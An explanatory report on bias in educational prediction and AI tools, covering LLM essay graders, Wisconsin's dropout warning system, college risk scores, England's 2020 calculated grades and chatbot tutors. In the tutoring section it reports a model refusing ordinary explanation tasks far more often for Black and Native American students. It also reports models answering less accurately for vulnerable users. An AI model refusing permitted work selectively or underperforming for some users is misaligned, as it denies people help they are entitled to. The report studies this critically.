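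Even the ten-point gap is uncertain evidence about income. Thirty gradings of one pair of samples reliably show that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored these two texts differently, but not that it would respond the same way to other signs of wealth. A quinceañera, a celebration of a girl's fifteenth birthday in many Latin American families, suggests ethnicity as much as income. The final answers also differ in the example in the study's summary, with $23.03 in the Whole Foods version and $23.0 in the Dollar General version. This may be a misprint, but if the models received the text in that form, there was a legitimate reason to mark the second version down.

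UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* (2024) found no significant difference between racial groups in either AI model's errors. UPchieve, a nonprofit that offers free online tutoring, had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus estimate students' standardized math test scores from transcripts of real tutoring sessions, then compared the estimates with the actual scores. Using test scores avoided biased human grades. The students' own language was the only sign of their race in the transcripts.

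But the study was too small to show that the models were fair. UPchieve kept 66 sessions, and the published statistics imply that about 46 entered the main test, spread over five groups. With an average of about nine sessions per group, the test could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was well over a standard deviation. The largest gap was between Asian and white students, and the uncertainty around all the gaps was wide.

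The more useful finding is that the scoring was unreliable. The models tended to accept students' statements that they were bad at mathematics, regardless of their work. UPchieve suggests that this could hurt students from cultures that value modesty. The models also commented on professionalism and engagement even when told to consider only mathematics, and small changes to the prompt altered what they assessed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which UPchieve dropped from the main study, gave over 90% of students either 0 or the maximum of 1,400.

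### Names and descriptions

Telling the grader about the student can change the score of an identical essay, although the direction varies. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a test by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave the same writing sample different scores depending on the student's stated race, class and type of school. In a later study, *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 teenagers on a 100-point scale. Adding demographic details raised scores by about 2.2 points. White and Hispanic students each gained 1.7 points, while Black and Asian students had no significant gain. The researchers suspect that newer models overcorrect in favor of marginalized students. A simpler explanation, given white students' gain, is that the models became more lenient when the prompt described a person. When the prompt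 included both demographic details and a scoring guide, scores did not differ significantly from those given with neither.

The best evidence on current models comes from *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026). Popov asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing quality of four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. Each model rated each version 152 times. The table shows how much higher or lower a document scored with "from Chen" in the filename than with "from Sergey".

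| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework for a teaching certificate | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Part of a popular book | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Article on junior chess | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Answer to an economics exam question | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The averages are close to zero, but an auditor using only the book would have found a statistically significant penalty for a Chinese name from Gemini, and one using only the exam answer would have found a significant effect in the opposite direction. This is a serious problem for any audit that uses a single piece of work, including the one with Whole Foods and Dollar General. Popov's test has only one name of each kind, and none of its documents is a school essay.

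### Why the results disagree

Differences in model and prompt explain some of the clearest conflicts between findings. Eight models graded the same mathematics work and differed by zero to ten points, and GPT-4o's extra penalty for Asian Americans did not recur when another team supplied sample essays. A finding about one grader is therefore weak evidence about another, and most of the models in these studies are now out of date.

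The cue used to signal a person's group matters at least as much. Tonneau and colleagues, as summarized in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), tested different cues for the same group over 14.8 million prompts and found that the choice of cue changed both the size and the direction of the apparent bias. Names seem to be a weak cue. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) changed only the applicant's name in 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

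Changing the student's name moved average grades by at most 0.05 points out of 10 in Popov's study, while informal or non-native English lowered essay scores by 0.9 to 1.9 points in the study by Jadhav and colleagues. The studies used different models and texts, but the size of the gap suggests that a student's language contributes much more to unequal grades than information about who the student is. An audit that changes only names would not detect the effect of language.

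Whether it is unfair to deduct points for a student's English depends on the subject and the benchmark. An English test is partly meant to measure command of the language, so an auditor needs human raters to judge how much it should count, and those raters may have their own prejudices about accent and dialect in writing. In mathematics or science, a correct answer in clumsy English is still correct, so any points lost for the English are a grading error.

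## Do dropout warnings and predicted grades misjudge poor and minority students?

Unlike an automated grader, which scores finished work, a dropout warning or a predicted grade estimates how a student will do, based on how earlier students with similar records turned out. If earlier students from poor or minority families did worse, the software will usually predict the same for current ones, including many who will do well.

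### How a school record becomes a risk label

Early-warning systems spread through American high schools after two pilot studies in 2007 found that attendance, behavior and coursework could identify likely dropouts in Chicago and Philadelphia. By 2015 about half of public schools had one, according to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023).

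They studied the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023. Every year the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent groups of students whose graduation results it knew. Graduation comes years after the prediction, so the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 learned from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016. DEWS used more than 40 pieces of information about each student and their school, including test scores, race, gender, family income and the makeup of the school. It also used absences, suspensions and changes of school, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

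The model gave each student a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of graduating within four years of starting high school, and a margin of error, which was about 3 points for most students. Students got a high-risk label if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, a low-risk label if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and a moderate-risk label otherwise. With a margin of 3, a score of 75 meant high risk, 77 moderate risk and 82 low risk. About 11% of students got the high-risk label each year and 6% the moderate-risk label.

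Schools saw the labels as red, yellow or green next to each name on an online dashboard. The main users were high school counselors, who used the labels to decide which new ninth graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk students, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department never prescribed what schools should do for them, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Two Black students at Cudahy High School, near Milwaukee, did not learn that the system existed until a reporter called.

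### False alarms in Wisconsin

The reporter worked for The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology. Its 2023 investigation concluded that the system did not work and might be making teachers see students of color more negatively. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) reports that the predictions were wrong nearly three quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. The two Cudahy students describe their reaction in the same piece.

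The three-quarters figure can only refer to the high-risk labels, since nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues examined about 215,000 students and found a similar rate of false alarms, with just under 70% of those labeled high-risk graduating on time.

Most false alarms resulted from the department's choice of cut-off. A student with a 75% chance of graduating counted as high risk, and even if that estimate is exactly right, three out of four such students will graduate. The scores were also too pessimistic for almost everyone. Still, the label was informative, because high-risk students failed to graduate on time about ten times as often as low-risk ones. But by these rates, more than a third of the students who did not graduate on time had been labeled low risk.

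Perdomo and colleagues seem to contradict The Markup on race. They found that the scores were more accurate for non-white students, and that white students looked riskier than they were. Among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, white students scored about 35 and non-white students about 60. A school that helped students with the lowest scores first would have put white students ahead of non-white students who needed help just as much. The same happened to poor students and students with disabilities.

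Both findings can be true because they count different students. In 2019–20, 94% of white students and 75% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time. Suppose the state labels 5 of every 100 white students and 40 of every 100 Black students high-risk (these shares are invented), and 70% of the labeled students in each group graduate anyway. The label is then equally reliable for both groups, but 28 of the 75 Black graduates, or 37%, had been labeled high-risk, compared with about 4% of the white graduates. A Black student who was going to graduate could therefore be far more likely to get a false alarm, even though the system ranked white students as too risky.

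### Did the labels help students graduate?

A warning that looks like a false alarm may have helped the student graduate, for example if a counselor saw the red label and arranged tutoring.

To find out how often this happened, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and below the cut-off. A student with a score of 75.4 and one with 75.6 are practically alike, but the first got a high-risk label and the second a moderate one. If the label led to useful help, the graduation rate should jump at the cut-off. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, comes close to a randomized experiment for students near the cut-off.

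| Change of label | Students compared | Effect on graduating on time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The high-risk label may not have helped students at all, which is how The Markup (2023) read the research, but a gain of five points in graduation rates fits the data better than no gain. That would be a large gain, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The final version of the research, which Perdomo and colleagues published in 2025, also leaves the question open. Even a 12-point gain would account for only about a sixth of the false alarms, the labeled students who graduated, so most of them would have graduated without the label.

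The estimate also applies only to students near the cut-off, most of whom were going to graduate, so it can't show what the label did for a student with a score of 30. Experiments elsewhere are inconclusive. In a randomized trial at 73 Midwestern schools, those that introduced an early-warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no fewer suspensions or low grades.

Perdomo and colleagues doubt that a state needs individual scores. Among students at the same Wisconsin school, race, gender and test scores were only weakly related to graduation, and just five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They calculate that choosing whom to help by school and district alone would have raised graduation rates at least as much as DEWS did, without labeling individual students as high risk. But this approach depends on Wisconsin being highly segregated, and they warn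 against assuming that it would work somewhere like New York City.

The department at first defended the system. In May 2023 PBS Wisconsin quoted it as saying that DEWS used the past to predict the future in order to "change course in the present". That September Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, raised a legal objection. Under American civil rights law, a government that treats people differently by race needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored method. Preventing dropout is a compelling reason, but that defense is weak if the system does not prevent it.

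On October 12, 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed the scores from school dashboards. In a letter to school districts, it called this a pause to explore tools that meet schools' current needs, and did not mention race or false alarms. In August 2026 the scores were still unavailable, and the department's website still said it was evaluating the system's future. Meanwhile, the department tells schools to identify at-risk students from their own data, so counselors still make such predictions, but outsiders no longer have a statewide set of scores to check.

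### Race as a risk factor in college advising

Colleges use similar software, and its warnings can influence what a student studies. More than 500 American universities used Navigate, a program from the education company EAB, when Feathers investigated it for The Markup in 2021. EAB trained a separate model for each university, using two to ten or more years of data on that university's past students. The risk score estimated how likely a student was to drop out if they stayed in their chosen major.

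At four large public universities, the software rated Black students as high risk at two to four times the rate of white students. Nearly all the universities whose models the reporters examined used race as a predictor, and in several models it was listed among the most influential variables, according to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021). Advisers rarely learned how the software calculated the scores, and administrators at Texas A&M did not know that race was an input.

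A group may receive more warnings because its students do drop out more often. The published ratios do not show how many of the students rated high risk later dropped out.

More troubling, the software's Major Explorer feature showed advisers how a student's risk would fall if the student switched majors. Faculty members told The Markup that this encouraged them to steer high-risk students into "easier" subjects and away from mathematics and science. Suppose a physics department has treated its Black students badly and many of them have left. A model trained on those records will rate physics as risky for the next Black student, and the adviser will see switching majors as the remedy. The reporting does not establish how many students changed majors for this reason.

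EAB answered that each university chose its own variables. The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) reports that EAB executive Ed Venit said the option to include race was meant to draw attention to disparities and push universities to act on them. After the investigation, EAB said it was reviewing the use of demographic data with its clients. Texas A&M took the risk scores off advisers' dashboards and asked for new models without race. The University of Massachusetts Amherst seems to have hidden the scores from some users but would not confirm it. The University of Houston changed nothing.

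After the Supreme Court's ruling on affirmative action, Liaison announced in *Affirmative Action*, a help page for its Othot software, that it would remove race from models that predict who will enroll. It left race available in models that predict who will graduate.

### Predicting who will finish college

The reporting on Navigate could not compare predictions with outcomes. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Inside the Black Box*, using a national survey that had followed American tenth graders from 2002. They predicted whether students who went to a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school, based on 27 common predictors such as school grades, family background and race. They trained four types of model on 80% of the students, tested them on the rest and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

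The table shows the results for one type, a random forest.

| | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree | 72% | 73% | 56% | 63% |
| Model predicted a degree | 84% | 89% | 60% | 61% |
| Graduates whom the model expected to fail | 12% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Non-graduates whom the model expected to succeed | 65% | 73% | 33% | 28% |

The model Gándara and colleagues tested was wrong about equally often for every group, but in different directions. Combining the rows shows that it judged about 73% of white students correctly, 75% of Black students and 76% of both Asian and Hispanic students. It was much too optimistic about white and Asian students, and it more often predicted failure for Black and Hispanic students who succeeded. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students.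 Gándara and colleagues cite several studies at individual colleges that also found more of these false predictions of failure for minority students.

They then tried four ways of reducing the differences. As with the tutoring models, giving more weight to successful students from disadvantaged groups had very little effect, which suggests that a shortage of such students in the data was not the main problem. A second method altered other variables, such as native language and family composition, so that they revealed less about race. This helped Black students in particular but left clear gaps.

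The other two methods built fairness into the training. The first, exponentiated gradient reduction, was the most effective of the four. It narrowed the gaps on all four fairness measures without closing them, and lowered accuracy by no more than two points. The second, a "meta fair classifier", narrowed the gaps in error rates but not the gap in how often the model predicted success. It also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, which is surprising because a fairness constraint restricts the model and normally lowers accuracy. Without an explanation for the gain, this result deserves less trust than the others.

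Hadis Anahideh, one of the researchers, told Education Week (2024) that some predictors are closely tied to race. College entrance test scores predict graduation well overall, but a low score may be a weaker predictor of whether a Black or Hispanic student will finish. Other important influences are missing from the data. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* mentions campus climate and family support, which colleges seldom record.

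No college has used these models, and the students started college about two decades ago, so the study is better evidence of what standard methods do with standard data than of any particular product's error rates.

### When a wrong prediction hurts

The error rates in the table can help or harm the same group, depending on how a college uses the predictions. For example, a college might make predictions for 100 Black and 100 white students with these error rates.

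| | 100 Black students | 100 white students |
|---|---|---|
| Would not earn a degree, and flagged | 30 | 10 |
| Would not earn a degree, but missed | 15 | 18 |
| Would earn a degree, but flagged | 11 | 9 |

If a flag brings tutoring or a grant, the serious error is failing to flag a student who needs help. The model would then favor Black students, because it flags two thirds of those who need help but only about a third of the white students who do.

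In admissions, a false alarm is the serious error. The college would turn away 11 of the 56 Black students who would have graduated and 9 of the 72 such white students, so a capable Black applicant would be about 60% more likely to be wrongly rejected. Advising a student to drop a science major because of a false alarm has a similar effect, though the student can refuse.

High school warnings fall somewhere in between, because one label can bring help and also lower expectations. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that a prediction improves a student's results only if someone acts on it, for instance by providing tutoring. If a school has no tutors, the student gets only the label. Maurice Newton, one of the two Cudahy students, said that being called "high risk" takes away a struggling student's motivation. The other, Mia Townsend, had a counselor who would not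 recommend advanced classes because of her uneven grades. She signed up anyway with a friend's encouragement, and enjoys them. Nothing indicates that the counselor had looked at her DEWS score, but a red label might well lead a counselor to make the same decision about a student with better grades.

Neither effect has been measured well. The Wisconsin estimate combines them, so a label that helped some students and discouraged others would show up as a small average gain. In IHEP's interview *How can colleges use predictive algorithms equitably*, Denisa Gándara recommends that the software itself explain how to read a score and where it may be biased, and names EAB as a company that has begun to do so.

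### England's calculated exam grades

In England in 2020, predictions became students' official grades. When the pandemic closed schools in March, the government canceled GCSEs (the exams students take at 16) and A levels (the exams at 18 that decide university places). The exam regulator, Ofqual, had to provide grades without exams.

Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have earned in each subject and to rank the students. The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A levels at the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Some schools were also more generous than others. Ofqual therefore decided to keep the teachers' rankings but, in most classes, to replace their grades with ones from a statistical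 model.

For an A level, the model worked as follows:

1. Take the grades that the school's students earned in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Use national data to work out what grades students with those students' GCSE results would normally get.
3. Do the same for the class of 2020, and adjust the school's past results by the difference.
4. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
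5. Shift the grade boundaries slightly across the country, so that national results come out as expected.

For each grade, step 3 uses the formula

P = c + r(q − p)

where c is the share of past students at the school who got that grade or better, p is the share predicted from the past students' GCSE results, and q is the share predicted for the new class. The factor r is the share of students with usable GCSE records, taken from the past years or from 2020, whichever is lower. Ofqual gives the example of a school with 35 students in 2020 and an r of 0.89.

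| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Predicted, past students (p) | Predicted, 2020 class (q) | Share in 2020 (P) | Students by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 1 to 3 |
| B | 42.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 47.5% | 1 to 17 |
| C | 74.2% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 79.1% | 1 to 28 |

The 2020 class had somewhat better GCSE results than earlier classes, so the model raised the share of B grades or better by 4.8 percentage points. Before any national adjustment, the student ranked 17th got a B and the student ranked 18th got a C, however small the difference between them.

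The formula used a student's own exam record only to help describe the class as a whole, not to set that student's grade. If nobody at a school had earned an A* in three years and the new class had a similar record to earlier ones, the formula allotted it no A*s, so even an exceptional student ranked first would normally not get one. Students affected in this way were more likely to attend schools with weak past results, which in England often serve poorer areas.

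The method could not work for small classes. In a class of five, one student is 20% of the results, and a few years of such results are a poor basis for predicting the next class's grades. If a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both the 2020 class and earlier ones, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades. Ofqual acknowledged that this would raise results in some A level subjects, because teachers tended to be optimistic.

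Private schools gained from this rule because they tend to teach A levels in smaller classes. This effect did not require data on which schools were private. Two students whose teachers both expected an A could get different grades only because one was in a class of six and the other in a class of thirty. State schools with small classes benefited too, for instance in less popular subjects, but a large state college with a big class in every subject gained nothing.

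Ofqual checked for bias more thoroughly than most in this field. Before choosing the model, it applied the method to 2019, when the real results were known, and tested whether errors were related to a school's share of girls, white students, poor students, students with special needs or students whose first language was not English. The effects were mostly tiny. The largest was in GCSE history, where the model overestimated results by 1.6 points for every additional 10 points in a school's share of white students on free school meals. In GCSE English language, it underestimated results at the pass grade by a little over one point in schools with unusually many girls. Ofqual also analyzed the 2020 grades and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

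This is good evidence against a general penalty for poor or minority students, but it does not rule out the two problems above. The 2019 test used school averages, which can be accurate even if the best student at a weak school is graded too low and a weaker classmate too high. The published regression for English language also had no variable for private schools. Private schools teach a small share of students, so their gain would hardly show in a comparison of poor students with everyone else.

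Predicted results changed less from year to year than real ones. Ofqual found this reassuring because it made a wider gap between groups unlikely, but it also meant that a school that had improved would not get full credit for it.

In 51 of 55 A level subjects, more than 90% of predicted grades were within one grade of the real result, but that test left out small classes and assumed that teachers would rank their students correctly. Even a one-grade error can matter to a student who needs an A for a university place and gets a B.

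The authorities dropped the model in August 2020, days after students received their grades, after protests by students and schools. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020) set out the replacement, which gave every student the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade. This removed the advantage of small classes, since students in large classes could now also keep their teachers' grades. But it brought back the unfairness that Ofqual had designed the model to prevent, because students with strict teachers now competed for university places with students who had generous ones.

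## Do AI chatbot tutors teach differently when they know who the student is?

LLM chatbots explain things differently when the prompt describes the student. The most consistent change is simpler text for students from low-income families, while race and gender have usually made little difference. But the students in these studies were invented, and the prompts often didn't say what they already knew. Researchers have also mostly measured how the explanations read, not how well students would learn from them.

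### How a student's identity reaches the tutor

The most direct way to give a chatbot information about a student is to describe the student in a profile. A tutoring company can include one in the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, or a teacher can type one when asking for an explanation that suits a particular student.

A student's name can reach a chatbot by accident. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes how ChatGPT's memory feature could store a name mentioned in one chat and make it available in later ones. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of that user's chats.

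A student's messages also contain clues to their background, such as dialect, spelling or mistakes typical of a second language. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand et al., 2024) cites research in which LLMs inferred demographic details from student essays. So even a company that never collects data on students' race or income can't rule out that they affect its tutor's responses.

The usual explanation for such responses is that a chatbot writes one word or word fragment at a time, and the probability of each depends on everything in the prompt. If the phrase "low-income student" often appeared near words like "struggling" and "basics" in the training text, adding it to a prompt makes simple words and elementary examples a little more likely, even in an explanation of calculus. Nothing in the prompt indicates that income is irrelevant to calculus. If the developer has also instructed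 the chatbot to adapt to the student, it may treat income as a reason to change the explanation.

Chatbots have picked up such stereotypes, as their stories show. Faye-Marie Vassel of Stanford and three colleagues asked several models for stories about a "star" student and a "struggling" one. As Vassel describes in Stanford HAI's *How Harmful Are AI’s Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024), the struggling student overwhelmingly had a name that suggested a minority background, by a factor of a thousand in some settings. The star was often called Priya but almost never Maria. Sarah tended to be a high achiever who helped students called Jamal and Carlos.

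These stories don't show whether a model teaches students differently. The prompt required the model to cast somebody as the struggling student, which a tutor doesn't have to do. A model can also associate Jamal with failure in fiction and still explain fractions to a real Jamal the same way it would to anyone else. Audits of explanations found different results on race.

### Choosing and writing explanations

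Weissburg and colleagues tested nine models, mainly GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They described each student by one of 27 traits, which covered race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income.

In one task, the model chose from existing explanations of a subject, which were written at three or five levels of difficulty and shown in random order. This resembles a tutor that selects from lessons written by people. In the other task, the model wrote its own explanation of each of 207 subjects. Weissburg and colleagues estimated the American school grade needed to read each explanation by averaging the scores from three readability formulas.

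The prompt asked for an explanation appropriate to the student's "experience and prior knowledge". To follow that instruction, a model told only that the student is poor has to use poverty to guess what the student knows. The test therefore most closely resembles a tutor's first meeting with a student, before the student has answered any questions.

Weissburg and colleagues devised two scores to summarize the differences. For each group in a category such as income, they calculated

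Z = (group's average − average for the category) / standard deviation

The mean absolute bias is the average of the groups' Z values, ignoring their signs. The maximum difference bias is the highest Z minus the lowest. Suppose explanations for low-, middle- and high-income students average grade levels 10, 11 and 12, and individual explanations have a standard deviation of 2 grade levels. The Z values are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the mean absolute bias is 0.33 and the maximum difference bias is 1.

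Neither score shows which group got the simpler text. The formula as printed divides by the spread of the group averages, so averages of 10, 11 and 12 would get the same scores as averages of 10, 10.1 and 10.2. The scores can measure the size of a gap only if the researchers actually used the spread of individual results, as in the example.

Income had the highest mean absolute bias in all three main models, and income and disability had the highest maximum difference. Sex and race scored lowest on both measures. As a check, the researchers also described some students as beginners, average or experts. In nearly every experiment, the models' pattern for income closely matched their pattern for expertise, meaning they treated rich students much like advanced ones.

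The direction of the bias was less consistent. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for disabled students than for others, but wrote simpler explanations for them. Gemini and Llama tended to make choices that went against the usual stereotypes, but they wrote simpler explanations for poor and disabled students. The written explanations are probably better evidence than the article choices. Many models chose surprisingly easy articles for "experts", whereas the explanations rose in difficulty in the right order, from about grade 7 for a child to about grade 20 for an expert.

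The models changed the content of their explanations as well as the wording. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with an example of swapping apples for oranges with a friend, and suggested that a high-income student might be involved in international business. A Christian student learning about plumbing read that clean water is a gift from God. Every model often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, although the prompt was in English.

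Attempts to avoid bias can also create unequal treatment. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation in over 90% of cases when the student was Black or Native American, but in under 20% for every other group.

### Income, disability and language in India and the United States

Describing a student by a single trait is unrealistic. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to profiles that combined seven or eight traits. It used 100 Indian profiles, which included caste and medium of instruction (whether the student was taught in English or in Hindi or a regional language), and 100 American profiles, which included race and type of college. Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, chose or wrote explanations of mathematics problems. They also wrote explanations for JEEBench, a set of problems from India's entrance exam for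 engineering colleges.

All four models, in both countries, gave high-income students more complex explanations than they gave low-income students. Gupta and colleagues measured the gap using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and found values from 0.21 to 0.81. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen explanation for a high-income student is more complex than one for a low-income student 56% of the time at a d of 0.21 and 72% of the time at 0.81.

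The largest effect occurred when Qwen had to imagine being the student and choose a suitable explanation, rather than teach. On the same problems, the strongest effect in explanations that a model wrote was 0.42, from GPT-4o.

The table shows how large the differences were in school grades when GPT-4o mini explained the JEEBench problems.

| Profiles compared | Average grade level | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
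| Indian, high or low income | 11.11 or 10.68 | 0.21 |
| American, high or low income | 11.30 or 10.65 | 0.32 |
| American, without or with a disability | 11.57 or 10.70 | 0.43 |

Disability had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS 20B, which wrote slightly more complex explanations for disabled Indian students.

Most differences by race, caste and gender were not significant after correction for multiple tests, though Qwen showed some significant differences by race among the American profiles. Models might still respond to race indirectly, through the college a student attends. GPT-4o mini wrote slightly simpler explanations for students at historically Black colleges than for those in the Ivy League (d = 0.19). But the gap between community colleges and the Ivy League was a little larger (d = 0.23), so the model may have been responding to prestige rather than race.

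It seems odd that models with so many racial stereotypes show so little racial bias as teachers. One plausible reason is that developers have worked harder to suppress responses to race than to income, which gets less attention in public debates about AI. The stories also conveyed race through names and forced a choice between two characters, while these audits stated race outright, which makes it easiest for a model trained to avoid racial bias to recognize.

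Gupta and colleagues call medium of instruction the largest effect in India because the most complex 10% of mathematics explanations all went to students educated in English. But its average effect (d between 0.14 and 0.26) was smaller than that of income, and it was not significant for GPT-4o. The two also differ as information about a student, because someone who went to school in Hindi may well find long English sentences harder to read, whereas family income is no guide to whether a student already understands trigonometry.

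The differences grew when students had more than one disadvantage. High-income students at an Indian Institute of Technology, the country's most prestigious kind of engineering college, got explanations 1.15 grade levels more complex than low-income students at a state college. The gap between the most and least privileged profiles was 2.55 grade levels, but because that figure compares extremes, it is a bad guide to what a typical low-income student would see.

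Gupta and colleagues conclude that the disadvantages compound, meaning that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Part of their evidence is that the variance in grade level rose from 3.77 to 5.31 as they added traits to the profiles, but the variance would also rise if the effects merely added up. In either case, testing one trait at a time will understate the difference for a student who is poor, disabled and at a less prestigious college, and this is the finding that matters most for schools.

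### Is simpler text worse teaching?

Gupta and colleagues say that they do not regard simple explanations as inferior. Many students would learn more from a short, clear explanation than from a dense one, and expert writers work hard to simplify their text. Weissburg and colleagues argue that students learn best at a particular level of difficulty, so material that is too easy or too hard can harm them. If income is only weakly related to what students know, a tutor that uses it to set difficulty will give capable poor students material that is too easy and struggling rich students material that is too hard.

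The measured differences may also be too small to matter in many cases. The best known of the three readability formulas, Flesch-Kincaid, is

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

By this formula, the income gap of 0.43 grades among Indian students could come from sentences about one word longer. That alone seems very unlikely to affect anyone's learning. The gap of 2.55 grades would take six or seven extra words per sentence, which a weak reader would notice.

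These formulas also work badly for mathematics, where a line of algebra may have no words or sentences to count, and they ignore whether an explanation is correct. In the study, Qwen explained a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor to two students. The explanation for a wealthy, able-bodied student from a top college scored grade 18.66, and the one for a poor, disabled student from a rural area scored 8.42. Both wrongly subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. Voltages in such a circuit do not add up that way, and the right figure is about 173.

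The poor student was still worse off, in a way that readability does not measure. The experiment limited the length of each reply. The first explanation went straight to the calculation and, despite its mistake, reached the correct cosine of the phase angle. The second used so much of its space to explain what a lamp and a capacitor do that it was cut off before the solution. A tutor without such a strict limit might have finished, and a beginner might have needed the introduction, but a student who already knew the basics would have learned less from the second explanation.

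Giving some students wrong answers would be a clearer harm than giving them simple ones. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B answered correctly for some users but not for others. It attached short user biographies to multiple-choice questions, including 1,000 on science, and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. As the title indicates, the models performed worse mainly for vulnerable users. The test covered single questions, not lessons, and all three models are now old.

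### Whole lessons with a simulated student

Besides explaining, a tutor has to notice mistakes, decide how much help to give and keep the student trying. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether these parts of teaching vary with the student's background. In the experiment, one LLM tutored another that played the student.

The lessons used 907 mathematics problems and up to 500 problems each in physics and chemistry. The simulated student was always Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to act like an unmotivated eighth or ninth grader who makes believable mistakes and asks for help when stuck. In the main test, only the tutor received a description of the student, so any systematic difference between the lessons had to start with the tutor. One description was "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class". Others described the student as male, as an immigrant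 or native-born, as a native or non-native speaker of English, or as having a low, middle or high income.

Another LLM, gpt-oss-120b, judged each of the tutor's turns on five points:

- whether it correctly identified the student's mistake
- whether it avoided giving away the answer
- whether it led the student through the problem in small steps
- whether it gave the student something concrete to do next
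- whether it corrected mistakes without discouraging the student or pretending that a wrong answer was right.

Three people also labeled 180 of the turns, and the judge's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, depending on the point. The researchers also counted turns, words and questions, which requires no judgment.

They then compared two versions of each lesson, for example with a native and a non-native speaker. They ranked the problems by how much the two scores differed, added up the ranks where the first student got the better score (W₊) and those where the second did (W₋), and calculated

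r = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋)

An r of 0 means the differences balance out, and an r of 1 means they all favor the first student. Zhao and colleagues treat 0.10 as large enough to matter in practice. At that value, the ranks split 55 to 45 in the first student's favor.

The largest gaps were between native and non-native speakers and between immigrants and native-born students, mostly in physics. Averaged over the five points, the language gap was 0.281 for DeepSeek-R1 70B and 0.206 for GPT-5 mini, and DeepSeek's immigration gap was 0.216. Gaps by gender and income were smaller and more scattered. In mathematics, the tutors varied most in how they broke problems into steps and suggested what to do next, while in physics and chemistry they varied most in the tone of their corrections.

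More capable tutors were not fairer. Llama 3.1 8B, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the weakest of the five, exceeded 0.10 in only one of twelve combinations of subject and trait, while Qwen 2.5 7B exceeded it in seven.

These averages ignore the sign of r, so chance inflates them as it does ABROCA. By a standard approximation, a fair tutor would average about 0.08 if the two scores differed on 150 problems and more than 0.10 if they differed on 50. GPT-5 mini taught only 150 physics problems, to save money, and the calculation excludes problems with equal scores. Many of the smaller gaps could therefore be due to chance. DeepSeek's 0.281 is much harder to attribute to chance, which would typically produce an average that high only if the scores had differed on about ten problems.

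Physics and chemistry may also have looked worse than mathematics partly by chance, since mathematics had nearly twice as many problems. The tone of a correction also counts only in turns that follow a mistake.

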